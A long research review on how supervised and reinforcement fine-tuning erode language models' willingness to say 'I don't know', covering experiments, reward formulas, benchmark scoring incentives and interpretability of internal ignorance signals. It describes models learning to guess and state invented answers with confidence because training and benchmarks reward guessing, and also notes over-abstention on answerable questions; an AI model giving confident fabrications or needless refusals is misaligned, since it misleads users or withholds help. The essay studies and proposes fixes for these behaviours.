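The people who write fine-tuning data usually don't know which facts a particular model has learned, so they cannot easily leave out the harmful examples. Schulman expected the same problem when the answers come from another model. He thought a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more, because it has learned fewer facts than ChatGPT.

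Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that a model trained on an answer it does not know may simply memorise that question-answer pair, which he considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. He adds that training on another model's answers could also teach a model the opposite error, abstaining wherever the other model did, even on questions it could answer itself.

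One reader objection to Goldberg's essay is that the hypothesis fits only light fine-tuning that leaves the model's stored facts alone. If training updates all the parameters, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*, so the example teaches it a fact instead of teaching it to guess. Shen and colleagues' experiments count against this objection. Their fully fine-tuned models learned the new facts almost perfectly, but stopped abstaining on other questions and invented answers instead. Because these models had memorised their training pairs, the result also casts doubt on Goldberg's claim that memorising is harmless.

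The other objection cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than with pre-training alone. Another reader replied that the relevant chart pools models of different sizes. The comparison also starts from models with only pre-training, which have had no training in abstention and so have little of it to lose, while supervised fine-tuning can improve them in other ways. It does not cover models that have already learned to admit ignorance, which are the ones the loss of abstention concerns.

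### A test with relabelled questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed only the training answers to questions that a model did not know, which they call unfamiliar questions. To find these in the TriviaQA dataset, they gave Llama 2 7B, which had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, a few worked examples and sampled 12 answers to each question. They considered a question less familiar the more of these answers were wrong.

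When a model cannot answer a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Without using the question's content, the best it can do is a "blind guess", a single probability distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples. With cross-entropy loss, P matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues propose that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

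They first checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the familiar questions kept this even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On those unfamiliar questions, assigning B and C equal probability gives an average loss of about 0.69, compared with 1.39 for assigning all four letters equal probability.

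Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the other model moved towards equal probabilities for B and C only. The researchers plotted questions with each correct letter separately, so the correct answers to the test questions do not explain this shift. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar questions, so the models must have learned the pattern from those.

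The trivia experiment bears more directly on abstention. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three versions of the TriviaQA training data:

- The unchanged version gave the correct answer to every question.
- The targeted version replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".
- The scattered version contained "I don't know" equally often, but placed it without regard to familiarity.

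After training on the unchanged version, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. After training on the targeted version, it said "I don't know" more often instead. After training on the scattered version, it said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The model therefore learned to abstain selectively only when the training data paired "I don't know" with questions it could not answer.

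Ordinary fine-tuning data resemble the unchanged version because every question comes with an answer. "I don't know" never appears as the response to an unfamiliar question, so a model that has to guess blindly does best by giving it zero probability. This explanation matches Schulman's account and also predicts that invented answers should resemble the training answers.

Kang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in longer texts. They fine-tuned the model to summarise the plots of films and books, then asked it about titles of varying familiarity. It summarised *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* accurately. *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films with puppets, but the model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. As the titles became less familiar, the summaries stayed about as detailed, but more of the details were false. On average, 45% of the facts in its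 plot summaries were true.

These experiments are good evidence about the default behavior a model acquires, but they leave two gaps. Llama 2 7B had no prior alignment training, so the experiments do not show fine-tuning overwriting an existing habit of abstaining. Kang and colleagues also tested each model on questions from the same dataset as its training questions, whereas Shen and colleagues trained on contracts and tested on imaginary sports, which requires the new habit to generalize much further.

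### How training on one question changes the answer to another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this carrying over mathematically. Suppose a model takes one small training step on a question x with the answer y. They express the resulting change in its predictions for another question x′ as a product of three factors:

change in log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

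Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. G is the gap between the model's prediction for x and the answer it should have given. It contains the pushes on individual logits, such as 0.9 against "I" in the contract example. K measures how similar the two questions are to the model, meaning how much a parameter change that alters the output for x also alters the output for x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, given that the probabilities must add up to 1. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares G to a physical force, which A and K shape before it acts on the prediction.

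This formula applies directly to a single token, but a whole answer is more complicated because each token depends on those before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, therefore applies the formula only to the first token of a reply, as in the illustration above.

Suppose K were a single number, and its value between a training question and a new question were half its value between the training question and itself. Lowering the refusal logit difference by 10 on the training question would then lower it by about 5 on the new one, which is the shift assumed earlier for every question. If K between the two questions were zero, the new question would be unaffected. This picture is rough, because each value of K is actually a large table of numbers that changes during training. It does suggest why fine-tuning on contracts could affect questions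 about authors or sports. All of them are short factual questions about unfamiliar names, and the starting model responds to all of them with similar apologies.

Ren and Sutherland checked their analysis by tracking the probabilities of different replies during training. One of their example prompts is "How do you cheat in poker?", for which the training answer asks what the user means by cheating. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to this answer, several rewordings of it, answers to other training questions, unrelated sentences and scrambled text.

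Rewordings of the training answer became more probable along with the answer itself, while scrambled text quickly became less probable. Answers to other training questions also kept becoming more probable as replies to the poker question, although the model never saw them paired with it. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a hypothetical explanation for hallucinations in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from its answer to another.

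Their measurements support one part of the behavior-cloning hypothesis, namely that learning to answer some questions makes similar answers more likely on other questions. They did not track abstentions separately. Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, other replies must become less likely when these answers become more likely, but their results do not show how much of that decrease came from "I don't know".

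### How well the explanations fit the invented answers

Some of the invented answers in Shen and colleagues' study look like the model's training answers. The model trained on PISTOL gave the delivery address "953 Aupudl Street", which, like "941 Tncnje Way", consists of a number, a random-looking name and a type of street. A blind guess and borrowing from other training answers would both produce something like this.

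Other replies fit the strict version of Kang and colleagues' hypothesis less well. Versions of the model trained on the same contracts answered the question about Cardinal Farrell with "Ringo Starr's" and "a 14-year-old boy". A blind guess that ignored the question would have looked like an answer to a contract question, such as an address, price or period. These models seem instead to have learned to give a short, definite answer, and to have matched its content to the question. This is closer to Schulman's original idea, although a handful of published examples are too few to be sure.

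Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan's *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* offers a possible reason for this mixture. They found that fine-tuning on little-known facts makes a model less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all the facts had appeared in pre-training. They also proved, in a theoretical analysis, that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name of the person or thing in a question and give a generic but plausible answer. For example, if a question about Jaime Vasquez began with "When", a model that ignored the name might well answer with a year, such as "1983".

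Ignoring names could also remove a reason to abstain. The starting model declined questions about contracts partly because it did not recognise the companies, and a model that attends less to names would be less likely to detect an unfamiliar one. This is an inference, since Ghosal and colleagues studied the accuracy of answers rather than abstention.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that behavior cloning alone cannot explain their results, because how many facts the model forgot depended on whether the new names resembled ones it already knew. However, they measured forgetting on questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would do little harm on such questions, because the model has an answer to give. Their result therefore weakens behavior cloning as an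 explanation of forgetting, but they did not test whether behavior cloning causes a model to stop abstaining.

To test this directly, researchers would first measure how often an aligned model abstains. They would then fine-tune one copy on questions the model could already answer and another on the same number of questions it could not, with answers of the same length and format, until both copies answered every training question correctly. Finally, they would measure how often each copy abstains on a separate set of questions the original model could not answer. If behavior cloning is the main cause, abstention should fall much more in the copy trained on unknown facts. If it fell by about the same amount in both, the more likely cause would be training on data in which every question has an answer. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

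## How reinforcement fine-tuning rewards guessing

Supervised fine-tuning suppresses abstention by training a model on answers that never contain an apology. Reinforcement fine-tuning instead makes the model's own high-scoring replies more likely, so its effect on abstention depends on how "I don't know" is scored.

On mathematics and programming problems, a correct final answer usually scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a thousand.

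Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that at least one answer has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question with a finite number of plausible replies, provided that abstentions always score 0 and some reply scores 1. This is because at least one answer must then have some chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers restores a reason to abstain because, as explained earlier, answering then pays only above a certain chance of being right. To set this threshold at t, Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

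p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right therefore gains an average of 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores the usual scoring.

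### How the score changes the model

Training moves a model towards higher scores in small steps. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model writes several replies to the same question. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, of which one is correct, three are wrong and four are abstentions. The table shows how far each kind of reply's score is from the average under two scoring rules.

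| Reply | Score without a penalty | Distance from average | Score with a 1-point penalty | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.25 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstentions exactly as strongly as wrong answers. With the penalty, training makes abstentions more likely, because this model is right in only one of its four attempts. If the penalty is L points, an abstention scores above the average whenever the model's success rate among its attempts is below L/(1 + L), which is the same threshold t as before. Each training step therefore favors whichever has the higher expected score, answering or abstaining.

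Under the usual score, every reply to a question with no correct answer scores 0, so training on such questions has no direct effect on abstention. If reinforcement fine-tuning makes a model answer unanswerable questions, the model must have learned to do so from hard questions that do have answers.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They reviewed ten influential ones and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Even on WildBench, then, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than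 an invented answer.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the first test because it abstained more, not because it knew less.

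Benchmarks affect a model's behavior less directly than training rewards do. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they tend to keep whatever raises the scores. To illustrate the incentive, they had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy is lower than o4-mini's.

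### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of the training reward itself by training four models on 40,007 problems from mathematics competitions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through alignment training, while Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not.

The researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares each reply's score with a second model's prediction of that score. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 replies, or about five replies per problem. With every question, the researchers instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

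They then measured how often the models abstained on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains math word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and SUM contains altered competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across all models and test sets, the rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%, and most were 1% or lower.

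Abstention was already rare before training, with rates between 0% and about 20% when averaged over the three sets. The paper's headline reduction of more than 80% is relative to these low rates. The study counted a reply as an abstention only if it had the exact phrase "I don't know" inside the box that marks a final answer. Replies that pointed out the missing information without that phrase counted as failures, so the true abstention rates may be higher both before and after training.

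Shi, Zhao and Song did apply a KL penalty for departing from the original model, but with a weight of only 0.001. Even the complete reversal in the earlier example, with a KL divergence of about 1.76, would lower the reward by only 0.0018 points. Guessing would make up for this if it were right once in 400 attempts. The penalty therefore did little to keep the model from guessing when it should abstain.

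### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

To restore abstention, Shi, Zhao and Song replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary condition
- making a condition vague
- adding an impossible condition
- asking about something the problem never mentions
- removing the question itself

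Under its instructions, o3-mini had to try solving each problem it altered, change the problem again if it still had a solution, and avoid giveaway words such as "unknown". It could also decline to alter a problem.

In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. A model with ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on some unanswerable problems wrote that many sets of numbers would fit and answered "I don't know".

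Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations to be correct. They agreed only moderately, because it is hard to tell whether an olympiad problem still has a solution. Roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may therefore have trained the models to abstain wrongly.

The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The next table shows abstention rates after ordinary training and after training with 10% of the problems replaced.

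| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| SUM | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |

The three larger models gained from 69 to at least 90 percentage points on SelfAware, although all their training problems were mathematical. Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they tested the models only on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would also score close to 100%. Their accuracy tests rule out blanket refusal only in mathematics.

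Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely recovered, gaining 19 points on SelfAware but only 4 on UMWP and 1 on SUM. When the researchers replaced 30% of the problems with unanswerable ones instead of 10%, its average abstention rate rose to about 90%. This is possibly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. A model that almost never writes "I don't know" on a mathematics problem is rarely rewarded for it, and a larger share of unanswerable problems creates more chances for that reward.

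The accuracy costs of the 10% mixture were mostly small:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | −2 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Olympiad problems | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | −2 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | −8 | −7 | −10 | −3 |

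These changes are in percentage points. The researchers averaged over eight runs, but the AMC set has only 40 problems, so a 10-point loss corresponds to four problems.

The reward explains why accuracy should fall further as the share of unanswerable problems grows. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable, the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, and it has a probability p of answering an answerable problem correctly. Its expected reward is u for abstaining and (1 − u)p for answering, so abstaining is better whenever p is below u/(1 − u). This threshold is 11% with 10% unanswerable problems, 43% with 30%, and 100% with 50%, at which point such a model would do best to abstain on everything. In practice the models could partly distinguish the two kinds of problem, and the losses were much smaller. With half the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, Qwen2.5-7B's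 average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed above 50%.

### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

Companies use this kind of reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared such models with their ordinary counterparts on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

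A small Llama model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The researchers chose recall as the main score because the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

The clearest evidence about reinforcement learning comes from the published copies of Tülu 3. As described earlier, abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between pairs of replies. It then declined in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check. The copies from immediately before and after this stage differ only in that training. A 70-billion-parameter version showed consistent results.

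*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences also rewards made-up answers, because people who compare replies often favor confident, fluent answers over hesitant ones. This may be true of some preference data, but Tülu 3's abstention mostly improved during preference training. The effect probably depends on whether the data include cases where the preferred reply is an abstention.

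The study's best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This average comes from comparing Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a version that DeepSeek trained to reason, and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct with a reasoning version called s1.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved most.

However, the developers of both reasoning versions used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, so the 24% drop does not measure the direct effect of a reinforcement reward. The two versions may have learned to abstain less often by imitating the models that wrote the reasoning, or supervised fine-tuning may have reduced their abstention in the ways described earlier.

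More reasoning did not help models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues limited s1.1's reasoning to between 512 and 4,096 tokens, then made it answer. With more tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on altered school problems. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort. They suggest that the rewards favor definite answers, so extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to construct one. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also found that large reasoning models continually failed to abstain on mathematics problems with missing conditions.

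### Rewards that credit abstention

If the reward causes the problem, changing it should help. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the scores in the right-hand half of the GRPO example above: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. If a group contains one abstention and one hallucination and both score −1, neither is above the average, so training cannot favor the abstention. Scoring the abstention 0 puts it above the average, so training can favor it. During training with this reward, abstention became more common on questions that produced such groups, and less common where the group also contained a correct answer.

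Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also reward a model for explaining why it cannot answer. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y, so a good reply would say that y is missing. Their reward has these components, apart from a point for correct formatting:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
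| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 reasoning examples, including good abstentions, and then applied GRPO to a mix of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows the results on their main test, along with several variations.

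| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
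| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

The starting model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so its refusal gap was about −9 points. Training raised the gap to 48 points. Much of this gain did not need reinforcement learning, since the supervised stage alone brought abstention on unanswerable questions to 51.9%. Even putting five examples in the starting model's prompt raised that rate to 59.2%, which suggests that the rate was low partly because the model didn't use the expected wording.

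Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated both kinds of abstention, which fits the argument about rewards. It also produced the highest accuracy, about 10 points above Abstain-R1's. Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model but not with this version. However, Abstain-R1 was right on 72% of the questions it attempted, compared with 68% for the version trained without unanswerable questions. Some of its unnecessary abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers.

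The main test uses the same datasets as the supervised examples, so it may overstate how well the training generalises. On Abstain-QA, which the training did not use, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30% to 40%.

These rewards also differ in how they treat unknown questions, which have an answer that the model never learned. Abstain-R1's reward deducts a point for admitting ignorance on such a question but deducts nothing for a wrong guess. The training therefore encourages a model to recognise defective questions but to guess when it merely lacks knowledge. The mixed training of Shi, Zhao and Song neither rewards nor penalises abstaining on an unknown question. *TruthRL*'s reward favours abstention on any question where the model is more likely to be wrong than right, without requiring the developer to label unanswerable questions.

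A fixed penalty still sets the same confidence threshold for answering in every use, although some errors do far more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in each question, so that a single model can adapt to different penalties. They propose this for benchmarks, but a reinforcement reward could use the same rule.

### Whether newer reasoning models still guess

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, abstained less often than DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, on all three of Liang and colleagues' tests. The difference was largest on Abstain-QA, where R1 abstained on 9.1% of the unanswerable questions and V3 on 31.2%. On the answerable questions, R1's abstention rate was only about four percentage points lower than V3's, so its refusal gap was much smaller.

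More recent models vary widely in how often they abstain. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on most SimpleQA questions, so reasoning training doesn't always eliminate abstention. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, each had a negative total score and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

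Results from later in 2026 are also mixed. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The blog lists lower hallucination rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (50%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (36%), so the models differ considerably in how often they abstain when they don't know the answer. All three were tested after training was finished, so we can't tell from the scores how much reinforcement learning contributed to the differences.

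## Does the model still know that it does not know?

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning harms a model's ability to admit ignorance but leaves its internal signal of ignorance largely intact. Shen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning displaces the activations that encode abstention. Both groups support their view by measuring activations in Llama models of about eight billion parameters.

### How an aligned model represents ignorance

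For each token, a language model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Many properties of a text correspond to directions in this vector space, and the further a vector extends along a direction, the more of the property it indicates. Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream, which is called steering, and seeing how the output changes.

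Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions in a model's activations that separate names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. To find the directions, they used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary.

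Some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. For example, one direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The directions that most clearly separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

These dictionaries came from the version of Gemma with only pre-training, but the directions also controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training therefore seems to have reused a signal that formed during pre-training.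 The unknown-name direction also reduces the model's attention to a name when it retrieves facts about that name.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how such a signal leads to a refusal. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised that it could not find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features (directions with a recognisable meaning) promoted the apology. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default.

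When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

A familiar name can switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they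 have found only part of the mechanism.

Fine-tuning could disrupt this mechanism in several ways. If unfamiliar names began to activate the known-name features, the model would mistake them for names it knows. If the "can't answer" features no longer switched on by default, or no longer affected the first word of the reply, the model could still distinguish known from unknown names but would answer anyway. Training on hundreds of questions about unfamiliar companies, each with a definite answer, could plausibly have any of these effects. None of the studies described here traced the mechanism before and after such training.

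### Internal and expressed uncertainty

Even in released models that nobody has fine-tuned further, internal uncertainty and expressed uncertainty often differ. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured both in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For internal uncertainty, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and calculated

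semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If ten samples all name the same city, the entropy is 0. If they name ten different cities, it is about 2.3. For expressed uncertainty, another language model scored how much doubt each answer conveyed. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" conveys more doubt than "Bournemouth".

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between the two measures was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (real search questions) and 0.05 on PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The PopQA figure probably overstates the mismatch. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great uncertainty, but its semantic entropy is near zero because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama abstained on 43% of the PopQA questions but only 9% of the NQ-Open questions, so the NQ-Open correlation is a better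 guide.

Ji and colleagues also found a direction for expressed uncertainty by taking the model's average activation on questions it answered with doubt and subtracting its average on questions it answered confidently. Adding this direction made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction derived from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model more assertive by moving its activations against this direction, without making it any more certain internally.

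Nguyen and colleagues examined which parts of a model determine whether it answers. They defined the commit-abstain margin as the highest logit of any token that could start an answer minus the highest logit of any token that could start an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, they could split the margin into contributions from individual components.

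In each of the ten models, a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, largely determined the margin. Components that favored answering acted in earlier layers than those that favored abstention, which were often too weak to outweigh them. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a margin of 3.25, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as likely as the leading abstention token.

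The margin still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81 across the models and datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier trained on the components' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. Aligned models therefore already fail to use some of the information in their activations, and fine-tuning may only widen this gap.

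### Evidence that fine-tuning damages the signal

Shen and colleagues recorded Llama3-8B-Instruct's final-layer activations at the last token of each question, before and after they trained the model on PISTOL's invented contracts. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They derived the components from their 187 questions about invented concepts, then projected the vectors for other questions onto them.

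Before fine-tuning, questions about well-known facts were plotted apart from questions about PISTOL's contracts and TOFU's invented authors. After full fine-tuning, all three groups overlapped, and LoRA reduced the separation similarly. Some overlap is expected, because the model had learned to answer questions about the contracts. But it was never trained on TOFU's invented authors, and questions about them now looked the same in the plot as questions it could answer.

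Shen and colleagues support their interpretation with an upper limit on how much abstention can change:

|EA(θ) − EA(θ₀)| ≤ L · ‖W‖ · E‖h_θ(Q) − h_θ₀(Q)‖.

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ₀ and θ are the parameters of the starting model and the fine-tuned model.
- EA is the model's average abstention score on questions where it should abstain. The score is a smooth function of the logits and lies between 0 and 1. It could be the total probability of tokens that begin an admission of ignorance.
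- L is the most the score can change for each unit of change in the logits.
- W is the matrix that converts the final activation into logits, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.
- h(Q) is the final activation for question Q, so the last term is the average distance that fine-tuning moves the activations on these questions.

If an activation moves by a distance d, the logits change by at most ‖W‖ · d, so the abstention score changes by at most L · ‖W‖ · d. Averaging this bound over the questions gives the limit.

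If L · ‖W‖ is 0.1, the activations must move by at least 9 units on average for the average score to fall from 0.95 to 0.05. But a large movement does not imply a large fall in the score, because activations can move a long way in directions that have no effect on abstention. For example, if fine-tuning taught a model to begin its apologies with "Unfortunately" instead of "I", the final activations would move considerably, but the model would abstain as often as before. Shen and colleagues call the limit "intentionally modest".

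The claim that displacement is necessary relies on a formula that uses the same matrix W before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also changes W, which could reduce abstention even if the final activations stayed where they were. This complication does not arise when LoRA leaves W frozen.

A more serious problem is that the final-layer activation at the last token directly determines the first word of the reply. If a model used to begin with "I apologize" and now begins with "953", this activation must have changed, unless W changed instead. Before fine-tuning, the model was about to answer the factual questions and apologise in response to the others, whereas afterwards it was about to answer all of them. The activations for the two groups could therefore overlap in the final layer even if earlier layers still separated known from unknown questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language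 Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) notes that earlier work on harm refusal left out late layers to avoid directions that only reflect the output. Shen and colleagues also plotted the other layers, but their argument relies on the final one, and they did not measure separation numerically.

Another weakness is that the components were derived from 187 questions that are all unanswerable. They therefore capture how unanswerable questions differ from one another, for example in topic or wording, and may not include the direction that separates known from unknown questions. Suppose known and unknown questions are 2 units apart along one direction, with little variation within each group, while topic spreads both groups over 20 units along other directions. A plot of the largest components would show the topics and might hide the difference between the groups, though a trained classifier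 could find it easily.

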